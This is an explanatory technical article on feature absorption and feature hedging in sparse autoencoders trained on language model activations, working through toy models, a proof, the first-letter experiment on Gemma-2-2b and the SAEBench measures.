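# Absorption and hedging in sparse autoencoders: the trade-off and whether any architecture avoids both

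## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what are absorption and hedging?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. It developed from sparse coding, an older method from neuroscience and signal processing that describes a signal as the sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes SAEs as a standard tool with systematic failure modes.

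Absorption and hedging are two of these failures. In absorption, the part of the SAE that represents a general concept does not activate on some instances of that concept. In hedging, a part that should represent one concept also includes a piece of another. Fixes for one tend to cause the other.

### Activations, features and superposition

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with many dimensions (2,304 in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model that SAE researchers often use). According to the linear representation hypothesis, the model encodes each concept as a direction in this space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose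 activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents far more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. If so, a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts, and studying neurons one at a time won't reveal the concepts.

The true features are the directions that the model itself uses. Both hypotheses remain unproven. Barez and colleagues regard the linear one as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers also train SAEs on synthetic activations built from directions they choose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat such data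 as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails where the linear hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE converts an activation a into a list of L numbers, z, and then converts z back into an approximation of the activation, â:

z = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

Each of the L entries in z is the value of one latent. Each latent has a row in W_enc, called its encoder direction, and the further the activation points along that direction, the larger the latent's value. In the simplest case, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive at zero or active with a positive value. The encoder bias b_enc sets how far the activation must point along the encoder direction to make the latent active. Each latent also has a column in W_dec, called its decoder direction,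 which the SAE scales by the latent's value and adds to the output. The decoder bias b_dec is a constant that the SAE subtracts from the input and adds back to the output.

A latent's encoder direction determines when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Most SAEs don't require the two directions to be the same.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower a loss, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write in its general form as:

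loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

‖a − â‖² is the reconstruction loss, the squared error between the activation and its rebuilt version. Training averages it over many activations, so it is called mean squared error (MSE). S(z) is a penalty on having many active latents, and λ sets its weight. L_aux is an auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped firing, though some designs omit it. No term rewards a latent for matching a concept. Researchers hope that if activations really are sums of a few true features, the sparse description with the lowest loss will use those features.

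The number of latents, L, is called the SAE's width or dictionary size. It is normally several times the number of dimensions in the activation. Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2b, or roughly 7 and 28 times its 2,304 dimensions. Chanin and colleagues consider it almost certain that an SAE on a language model has fewer latents than the model has features, because even extremely wide SAEs appear to miss some.

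L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. It would be natural to use this count as the penalty, but a count does not change smoothly as the weights change. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, which leaves gradient descent with nothing to follow. SAE designers have found several ways around this:

- An L1 penalty charges for the sum of the latents' values instead of their number. On its own it has a loophole: the SAE could make every value smaller and every decoder column longer, which would lower the penalty without silencing a single latent. Designers close the loophole by fixing the decoder columns at unit length. The penalty still pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active, and this harms reconstruction.
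- A TopK SAE has no penalty. For each input it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE, the design of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the budget to a whole batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest values among them. Inputs can then differ in how many latents they use. In one trained SAE, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the competition within the batch, so that the result for one input does not depend on the others.
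- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, below which the latent stays silent.

With TopK and BatchTopK, the designer chooses L0 directly. With L1 and JumpReLU, L0 depends on the penalty weight, which the designer has to tune to reach a given value. All of these methods push the autoencoder to use fewer active latents, an effect we can call "sparsity pressure".

### One pair of features, three dictionaries

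Suppose that a model has a feature f₁ for "city in the USA" and a feature f₂ for "New York". Because New York is a city in the USA, f₂ can be active only when f₁ is, but f₁ can be active without f₂. The two features form a hierarchy, with f₁ as the parent and f₂ as the child. Suppose also that their directions are orthogonal unit vectors and that the model has no other features. The activation is then always zero, f₁ (for Chicago, say) or f₁ + f₂ (for New York). In a toy model of this kind, Chanin and colleagues made f₁ active alone on 20% of inputs and together with f₂ on another 5%.

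A faithful SAE with two latents would give one to each feature:

| Faithful SAE | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 | f₂ | f₂ |

Chicago activates latent 1. New York activates both latents, and their outputs add up to f₁ + f₂. Latent 1 alone is enough to tell whether a text mentions an American city.

This is not what training produces. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, the paper that named absorption, trained an SAE on a parent and a child with the same firing rates, plus two unrelated features, and gave it a latent for each of the four. The unrelated features came out right. The parent and child did not:

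| Absorbing SAE | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ − f₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |

Chicago still activates latent 1. On New York, f₁ adds one to latent 1 and f₂ subtracts one, so the latent stays at zero. Latent 2 fires alone, and its decoder supplies both directions. The reconstruction is perfect and uses one active latent where the faithful SAE needs two, so sparsity pressure favours it. Latent 1 now detects cities in the USA except New York. Its strongest examples would still be American cities, so a person who inspected them would most likely label it "city in the USA" and miss the exception.

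Now take away one latent. A faithful SAE with a single latent would have f₁ in both encoder and decoder, and would simply leave out whatever is specific to New York. In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, training mixed in a part of the child instead, about a quarter as large as the parent's:

| Hedging SAE | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ + ¼f₂ | f₁ + ¼f₂ |

If we scale both directions to unit length and ignore the biases, the autoencoder reconstructs Chicago as roughly 0.94f₁ + 0.24f₂ and New York as roughly 1.18f₁ + 0.29f₂. The reconstruction of every American city now includes some of the New York direction, f₂, while New York's own reconstruction keeps less than a third of it. This compromise gives a lower reconstruction loss because errors are squared, so one large error adds more to the loss than several small ones.

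The tables also show how to tell absorption from hedging. Absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder differ. Latent 1 reads f₁ − f₂ but writes f₁, and latent 2 reads f₂ but writes f₁ + f₂. Hedging makes the encoder and decoder wrong in the same way, so they still match.

When a latent is used to detect a concept, absorption makes it miss some cases unpredictably, and hedging makes it partly track something else. Both problems also affect steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a latent's decoder direction. Suppressing the absorbing "New York" latent also removes "city in the USA", and amplifying the hedged "city" latent pushes the model towards New York. SAEs perform worse than simpler methods at both detecting concepts and steering, and Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons.

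### How the two errors differ

*Feature Hedging* sets the two errors side by side. Its main contrasts are these:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity pressure | Reconstruction loss |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |
| Encoder and decoder | Differ | Change alike |

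The trade-off comes from the SAE's width. The same parent and child features produce hedging if the SAE has room for only one of them and absorption if it has room for both.

In the small toy models of Chanin and colleagues, correlation without hierarchy seems to be harmless as long as the SAE is wide enough, whereas hierarchy causes trouble with one latent or two. To test correlation alone, they changed their model so that f₂ could also occur without f₁, but less often than with it. An SAE with one latent still hedged, at least when the L1 penalty was weak, but an SAE with two latents recovered both features exactly. When they made the features anti-correlated, so that f₂ was less likely when f₁ was present, the single latent took on a negative component of f₂, and a second latent again solved the problem.

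The contrasts are somewhat less sharp than they look in the table, because a weaker form of absorption can apparently occur when the hierarchy is only approximate. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues changed their toy model so that the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent had a value of 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.67 when the child was there too, which they call partial absorption.

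It is also not always clear what counts as hedging. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with five latents on five correlated features, of which two were active on average. The SAE learned every feature correctly with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8 it mixed correlated features together, even though it had a latent available for each one. They consider this related to hedging, except that the cause is too few active latents rather than too few latents in total.

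Not everyone uses these terms in the same way. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, describes hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. This is nearly the reverse of the original definition in *Feature Hedging*, where a mismatch points to absorption. *HiPACE* rules out hedging as an explanation of its results because the encoder and decoder directions in Pythia-160m, a small open language model, have a median cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 would mean identical directions). But this figure cannot rule out hedging under the original definition, because a hedging latent's encoder and decoder directions would also be closely aligned.

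### Absorption and feature splitting

Absorption is also easy to confuse with feature splitting, an effect researchers had already described. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a narrow SAE has several more specific latents in a wider one. For example, latents for "algebra" and "geometry" may replace a latent for "math". Chanin and colleagues found a simple case in a Gemma Scope SAE, which had one latent for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a lowercase "l". Together the two latents cover the concept "starts with L", and the division between them is easy to see. Whether such a split is a problem depends on whether the user wants the general concept or the more specific ones.

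In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept, in no pattern a person would guess. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with four dog breeds. One latent responds only to Border Collies and another responds to the other three breeds, so the second looks like a general "dog" latent until it is tested on a Border Collie.

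Sources differ on whether absorption is a kind of splitting. The glossary in *A is for Absorption* defines it as a problematic form of splitting, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) calls it a "cousin", and Barez and colleagues contrast the two. To identify splitting, Chanin and colleagues train a simple classifier for a concept on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as a perfect score) by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. The capital and lowercase "L" latents pass this test.

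To look for absorption, they then search for tokens on which a linear probe detects the concept but no latent in the split fires. The probe is a classifier trained on the full activation with labelled examples. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead.

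## Why does a wide dictionary absorb general features into specific ones?

The "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short" because staying off lowers the training loss. When Chanin and colleagues first described absorption in 2024, they suspected that sparsity pressure caused it but had no proof. A later version of *A is for Absorption*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, includes a proof for one parent feature and one child feature.

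### The proof, step by step

The proof uses the same setting as the example of "city in the USA" (f₁) and "New York" (f₂), without biases and with other latents that handle all other features perfectly. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction has moved into the child's decoder:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Latent 2 | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

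This is the faithful SAE at δ = 0 and the absorbing one at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues call the family δ-absorption.

They first check the reconstruction. Chicago has the activation f₁, which gives latent 1 a value of 1 and latent 2 a value of 0, so the output is f₁. New York has the activation f₁ + f₂. Latent 1 gains 1 from f₁ and loses δ to f₂, which leaves 1 − δ, and latent 2 has a value of 1. The output is:

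(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The two δ terms cancel. Whatever latent 1 stops contributing, latent 2 supplies, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ.

The L1 penalty does depend on δ. The latents' values add up to 1 for Chicago and to (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ for New York. If p₁₀ is the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ the probability of both features together, the average sparsity cost is:

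p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The slope of the loss with respect to δ is −p₁₁. As long as the child ever occurs, more absorption lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum at δ = 1.

In the running example, the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on another 5%:

| δ | Value of latent 1 on New York | Average number of active latents | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with unit-length decoders |
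|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

The number of active latents doesn't fall until absorption is complete, because New York activates both latents for any δ below 1. But the L1 penalty falls continuously as δ rises to 1, so gradient descent can lower it by increasing δ gradually.

The last column corrects for a simplification in the proof, which lets latent 2's decoder get longer as it takes on more of f₁, reaching a length of √2 at full absorption. L1 designs normally fix decoder columns at unit length, so latent 2 needs a larger value to produce the same output. The L1 penalty for New York is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41. The total penalty falls by about 10% instead of 17%, but it still falls at every step. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up to the original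 paper, describes an SAE trained on features with these firing rates. When both parent and child were active, only the child's latent fired, with a value of 1.42, almost exactly √2.

The proof shows that the loss decreases towards absorption within this one family of encoders and decoders, but not that training must end there. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that when a parent feature is active exactly when at least one of its children is, the hierarchy gives rise to absorbing patterns that are partial minima of the loss. At a partial minimum, no change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone lowers the loss. Training can get stuck at such points, which may be why absorption persists even when researchers train carefully.

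### When absorption has a price

In the proof, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and reconstruction stays perfect, so any positive penalty weight λ favours absorption. When features are less idealized than the proof assumes, absorption makes reconstruction somewhat worse, and the result depends on whether the lower penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error.

The strength of the "city" feature may vary from one mention of New York to the next, but an absorbing latent writes f₁ and f₂ in a fixed ratio, so it can't match the variation. Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength slightly in a toy model, and the result was another form of partial absorption. When both features had a strength of 1.00, the parent's latent fired weakly, at 0.22, to correct what the child's latent supplied. It fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and didn't fire at 0.75.

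Absorption also causes reconstruction error if the child sometimes occurs without its parent, because the child's latent then adds the parent's direction when the parent is absent. This explains why absorption was only partial in the toy model with an imperfect hierarchy. A stronger sparsity penalty can outweigh this error. In a version of that test in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, raising the penalty weight from 0.005 to 0.02 completely silenced the parent's latent whenever both features were active.

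Since absorption needs an encoder that differs from the decoder, an obvious remedy is to make the two share weights. In the same toy models, an SAE with shared weights recovered the true features, even with ten features squeezed into nine dimensions, although its reconstruction was no longer perfect. But according to *Broken Latents*, a sequel to that post, SAEs with shared weights trained on Gemma-2-2b still seemed to show absorption or something like it. Sharing weights also failed in toy models where the SAE, like those trained on real language models, had too few latents for all the true features.

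### Absorption with a fixed budget

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so absorption in them must come from the reconstruction loss. Suppose a TopK SAE can use only three latents on a text with four true features: "city in the USA", "New York", "rain" and "past tense". A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature has to leave one out of the reconstruction. A dictionary with absorption can represent both "city in the USA" and "New York" with one latent, which leaves the other two for "rain" and "past tense".

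Even partial absorption reduces the error. If the budget keeps latent 1 from firing on New York, latent 2 still supplies δf₁, so the missing part is (1 − δ)f₁ and the squared error is (1 − δ)². This falls as δ grows toward 1, so gradient descent again increases δ.

Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE on a toy model with 12 orthogonal features. Ten of them fired independently, each on 15% of inputs. The other two were a parent, which fired on 40% of inputs, and a child, which fired on 60% of the inputs where the parent fired. With a budget of two latents per input, the SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

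This happens because the firing rates put an average of 2.14 true features in each input, slightly over the budget. Absorbing the parent whenever the child is present reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, slightly under the budget. The experiment therefore shows that absorption doesn't require an L1 term, but it doesn't show whether a larger budget would remove the pressure to absorb.

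### The first-letter experiment

To find absorption in a language model, researchers need a general concept they can label correctly for every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. Anyone can check whether a token starts with S, and this concept forms a strict hierarchy with specific words, since "short" always starts with S.

They gave Gemma-2-2b prompts that list a few words with their first letters and end with a new word, whose first letter the model has to supply. They recorded the model's activation at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. They then ran the activations through all the Gemma Scope residual stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. These are JumpReLU SAEs trained on the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. To cover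 other models and another SAE design, they also trained L1 SAEs on the first eight layers of two small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. One latent, or at most a couple, clearly stood out. Choosing instead the latent that best classified the letter on its own gave nearly identical results. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes did. Letter latents in low-L0 SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in high-L0 SAEs caught most words but also fired on many wrong ones.

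The "short" example comes from an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. The latent that replaces the main "S" latent on this word adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. Its decoder has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, against 0.52 for the main latent, but it fires about five times as strongly.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses the "S" component of the "short" latent or whether that component is only a coincidence of geometry. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's raw score (logit) for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that it would not affect the result. Removing the "short" latent lowered this measure far more than removing any other latent. When they took only the probe's direction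 out of the "short" latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, so the model was relying on the "S" component to spell the word.

In another test, they switched off the latent for a word's real first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. With the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, which confirms that the main letter latents also matter to the model. But the effect varied widely around the average, from a complete change for some words to none for others. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

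To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues took a random sample of at most 200 test words per letter that the probe detected but the letter's latents missed. For each word, they estimated which latent's removal would most damage the model's answer. They counted the word as absorbed if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025 and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

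The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The authors chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the exact values seem to matter little. A typical absorbing latent has an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect is well below 0.5, so the authors expect that requiring the absorbing latent to lead the others by any amount between 0.5 and 3 would work equally well.

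Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied a lot between letters and showed no obvious pattern by layer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same trends in another set of SAEs with a similar test. Averaged over the 26 letters, TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents absorbed 22–32% of words at an L0 of 20 to 40. None of the TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, at any of three widths, absorbed more than 2.4%.

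### Why more latents mean more exceptions

A child feature can absorb its parent only if the dictionary has a latent for the child. If a narrow dictionary has no latent for "short", the general "starts with S" latent has to fire on that word, because no other latent supplies that direction. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and the general latent may fail to fire wherever one of them does.

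In the running example, New York accounts for 0.05 of the 0.25 of inputs that mention an American city. Once New York has its own latent and absorption is complete, the "city" latent misses 20% of its cases. Suppose a wider dictionary adds a latent for Los Angeles, with direction f₃, and Los Angeles accounts for another 0.05. The encoder of the "city" latent can now become f₁ − f₂ − f₃, and the latent then misses 40% of its cases. Under the assumptions of the proof, absorbing a child lowers the loss by an amount equal to how often the child occurs, so absorbing even a rare child does so once that child has a latent. If every American city had its own latent, the "city" latent might never fire.

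This also helps explain why the exceptions look arbitrary. Which cities or words have their own latents depends on the training data, the width of the SAE and probably some luck.

The loss also doesn't require an SAE to represent a concept the same way every time. It scores each activation separately, so "starts with S" can come from one latent in "snake" and another in "short" without penalty. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues regard this lack of constraints across inputs as the root cause of both absorption and feature splitting. Their diagnosis is compatible with the proof, because sparsity pressure favors the inconsistent solution and no other part of the loss penalizes it.

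Absorption has many opportunities to occur because many features occur together. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* points out that almost any statement of the form "X is a Y" describes such features, as in "a dog is an animal" or "3 is a number".

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on width, from over 200 SAEs of seven designs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Pythia-160m. Absorption became worse in every design as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also became worse between 16,000 and a million latents in Gemma Scope SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2. But the team trained all its own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones had less data for each latent, which might account for part of the trend.

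### Measuring partial absorption

The original absorption rate is deliberately conservative. It counts a word only if none of the main latents activate and one other latent clearly dominates, so it misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working at around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2b, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it answers. Removing a latent at the word then has no effect.

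When Karvonen and colleagues inspected SAEs by hand, they found many cases that the original measure missed. In some SAEs, most absorption was partial, involved several latents, or both. Their version in SAEBench therefore replaces the removal of latents with a calculation that works at any layer. It takes each active latent's output and measures how much of it lies along the probe's direction. M is the total for the letter's main latents, and A is the total for all other latents that contribute a positive amount. The score for a word is:

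absorption score = A / (A + M)

The score is calculated only for test words that the probe classifies correctly. It is zero if M is at least as large as the amount of the probe's direction in the activation, because the main latents then account for all of it. SAEBench averages the score over all these words and reports one minus the average, so higher numbers are better.

For the New York example in the proof, with f₁ as the probe's direction, M is 1 − δ and A is δ, so the SAEBench score is δ. The original measure would be zero for any δ below 1. In the toy model where the parent's latent fired at 0.22, the original measure would also be zero, while the SAEBench score would be about 0.78.

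The greater sensitivity makes the score noisier. The formula has thresholds for ignoring latents that contribute little or barely align with the probe, but SAEBench sets them so low that they exclude almost nothing. Many active latents will overlap slightly with the probe's direction by chance, and because only positive contributions count towards A, these overlaps add up instead of cancelling out. A main latent that is slightly too weak for another reason, such as the general shrinking effect of an L1 penalty, will then look partly absorbed. Small differences in the score are therefore weak evidence about absorption.

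*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) deals with this by reporting both an average like SAEBench's and full absorption, which requires all the main latents to be inactive and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the probe's direction. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

Most published figures come from the spelling task, which may be an unusually bad case. Each letter has many words as children, and SAEs often have latents for individual words. A 30% absorption rate for first letters therefore doesn't mean that a latent for "deception" would miss 30% of deceptive text. SAEBench also counts every word in the model's vocabulary equally, however rare, so its score doesn't measure how often a latent would fail on ordinary text. The results also depend on the model. Karvonen and colleagues got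 substantially different patterns on Pythia-160m, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling less well.

Another objection is that the comparison is unfair because the probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept and the SAE is not. Chanin and colleagues reply that if a latent's own activations suggest it detects "starts with S", it should fire on words that start with S. The need for labels is a harder problem, because researchers can measure absorption only for concepts they can already label, and for those they could train a probe instead of using an SAE.

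## Why does a narrow dictionary mix correlated features?

A "New York" latent can absorb the general "city" latent only if the dictionary has room for both. When New York has no latent, the reconstruction loss pulls the "city" latent the opposite way, towards f₂. A short calculation for a single-latent dictionary shows why this happens and how much of f₂ the latent takes on.

### The calculation for one latent

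Suppose that the encoder and decoder share one direction, l, and that the SAE has no biases. Such an SAE is called tied. Since l has unit length, an angle θ is enough to describe any mixture of the two features:

l = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

At θ = 0 the latent is the faithful f₁, and at 45° it contains equal amounts of both features. The SAE reconstructs an activation a as (l · a)l, which is the closest point to a on the line through l. The squared error is ‖a‖² − (l · a)².

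For Chicago, a = f₁, so ‖a‖² is 1 and l · a is cos θ. The error is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ.

For New York, a = f₁ + f₂, so ‖a‖² is 2 and l · a is cos θ + sin θ. Subtracting the square of that sum, 1 + sin 2θ, from 2 leaves an error of 1 − sin 2θ.

As in the proof about absorption, let p₁₀ be the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ the probability of both features together. The average error is:

E(θ) = p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

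Tilting the faithful latent towards f₂ by a small angle θ adds about p₁₀θ² to the error on Chicago and removes about 2p₁₁θ from the error on New York, because sin²θ is about θ² and sin 2θ is about 2θ when θ is small and in radians. When θ is small enough, θ² is negligible next to θ, so the tilt lowers the total error. The faithful latent is therefore never the best one if the child ever occurs. This result depends on squaring the errors, and a different loss could favour the faithful latent.

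The error is lowest where its slope is zero:

tan 2θ = 2p₁₁ / p₁₀

With the running example's probabilities, 0.20 and 0.05, tan 2θ is 0.5 and θ is about 13°, so the latent's f₂ component is tan θ ≈ 0.24 times its f₁ component. This agrees with the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on these firing rates, in which the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. The error on Chicago rises from 0 to 0.05, the error on New York falls from 1 to 0.55, and the average error falls from 0.050 to 0.038.

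Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss of a one-latent SAE for two other pairs of probabilities. Both curves had a single minimum, somewhere between f₁ and the equal mixture. The formula gives its position:

| Parent alone | Parent with child | Best angle | Child's part relative to parent's | Error of faithful latent | Error of best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 13° | 0.24 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
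| 0.30 | 0.10 | 17° | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 40° | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.046 |

When the child is present most of the time, the best latent is close to an equal mixture of parent and child. When the child is rare, its weight in the mixture is roughly p₁₁/p₁₀, and including it reduces the error by roughly p₁₁²/p₁₀. A child that is ten times rarer therefore contributes about a tenth as much to the mixture and reduces the error by about a hundredth as much.

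A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing. Raising the L1 weight from 0 to 0.1 did not move the minimum of either curve. A hedged "city" latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a faithful one, because New York never occurs without "city in the USA". In the running example, hedging raises the latent's average value only from 0.250 to 0.255. At an L1 weight of 0.1, this adds 0.0005 to the sparsity penalty, while reconstruction error falls by 0.012.

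Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same error formula, in different notation, to explain why an SAE mixes features when its L0 is too low. They extend the argument about small tilts to any number of features and show that the faithful dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low, so gradient descent moves away from it wherever training starts.

### The latent as a principal component

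Principal component analysis finds the line that minimizes the total squared distance to a set of data points. A one-latent SAE can output only points on one line, so minimizing its reconstruction loss is the same problem. The angle of the best single latent, given by the formula above, is therefore the angle of the first principal component when the line has to pass through the origin.

Principal components are good summaries of data, but they rarely correspond to single concepts. With only one latent, sparsity can't separate the concepts either.

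The comparison also shows what changes when the SAE has biases, as real ones do. The decoder bias lets the line start anywhere, so the SAE can match ordinary principal component analysis, which subtracts the average first. Without a sparsity penalty, the best angle then depends on how much each feature's activity varies and how much the two vary together:

tan 2θ = 2 cov(f₁, f₂) / (var(f₁) − var(f₂))

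In the running example, this gives a child's part of 0.25, which is slightly closer to the trained SAE's value than the 0.24 from the version without biases.

If features are either on or off, their covariance is:

cov(f₁, f₂) = P(f₁) · P(not f₁) · [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)]

The term in brackets is how much more likely f₂ is when f₁ is present. As long as f₁ varies more than f₂, this difference determines whether the latent includes a positive amount of f₂, a negative amount, or none.

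### Hierarchy, correlation and independence

Chanin and colleagues tested all of these possibilities with one-latent SAEs. They used two orthogonal features in a space of 50 dimensions, both with a strength of 1, and made f₁ active on 25% of inputs. They then varied how often f₂ occurred with and without f₁:

| Relation between f₁ and f₂ | P(f₂) when f₁ is present | P(f₂) when f₁ is absent | Amount of f₂ in the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
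|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | Not needed |
| Hierarchy | 0.2 | 0 | Positive | No |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Sometimes |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | No |

With independent features, the latent matched f₁ exactly, but the decoder bias contained f₂ with a size of 0.2, the same as its firing rate. If the bias, which is the same for every input, contains an amount c of f₂, the average squared error along f₂ is 0.2(1 − c)² + 0.8c². This is lowest at c = 0.2, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 at c = 0.

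Chanin and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the decoder bias as a latent that is always on. Every feature is then a child of this latent, since the latent is on whenever the feature occurs, and the bias hedges on every feature that has no latent of its own.

This hedging in the bias seems to keep f₂ out of the latent. By the reasoning behind the first formula, a tied latent without biases would include f₂ at about 60% of the size of f₁, even though the features are independent, just because they sometimes occur together. The decoder bias accounts for the average amount of f₂, so including f₂ in the latent helps only if f₂ is correlated with f₁.

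In the positively correlated case, f₂ occurs without f₁ on 7.5% of inputs. A latent with some f₂ in its encoder can also fire on these inputs, so hedging incurs a larger sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues found clear hedging with an L1 weight of 0.001 and none with a weight of 0.1. They expect a stronger penalty to prevent hedging only when the correlation is weak enough.

In negative hedging, the SAE subtracts f₂ even though f₂ is usually absent. The reason is again the decoder bias, which adds some f₂ to every reconstruction. When f₁ is present, f₂ is less likely than usual, so the bias adds too much of it and the latent subtracts the excess. This negative component doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs, so a sparsity penalty doesn't discourage it.

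This could be the most common kind of hedging in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in SAEs with a low L0. They give the example of a latent for "French poetry" that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

### Dictionaries with many missing features

An SAE on a language model lacks latents for many features, and each latent can hedge on all of them at once. Suppose only five American cities are ever mentioned, each on 5% of inputs, and the SAE still has only one latent. The best direction for it is f₁ plus one fifth of each city's own direction. Its cosine similarity with f₁ is 0.91, so it would probably pass for a faithful "city" latent. But it reconstructs New York, Chicago and the other three identically, as an average American city. It is debatable whether this is a mistake, since "city in the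 USA" never appears in this example without one of the five cities.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on 50 randomly correlated features, whose firing rates fell steadily from 34.5% for the most common feature to 5% for the least common. An SAE of this width should ideally represent the 25 most common features and ignore the rest. On average, 7.6 of those 25 features were active on each input, and SAEs with an L0 near that number had the cleanest latents. Even these latents contained parts of the less common features, so choosing a good L0 did not remove the hedging caused by having too few latents.

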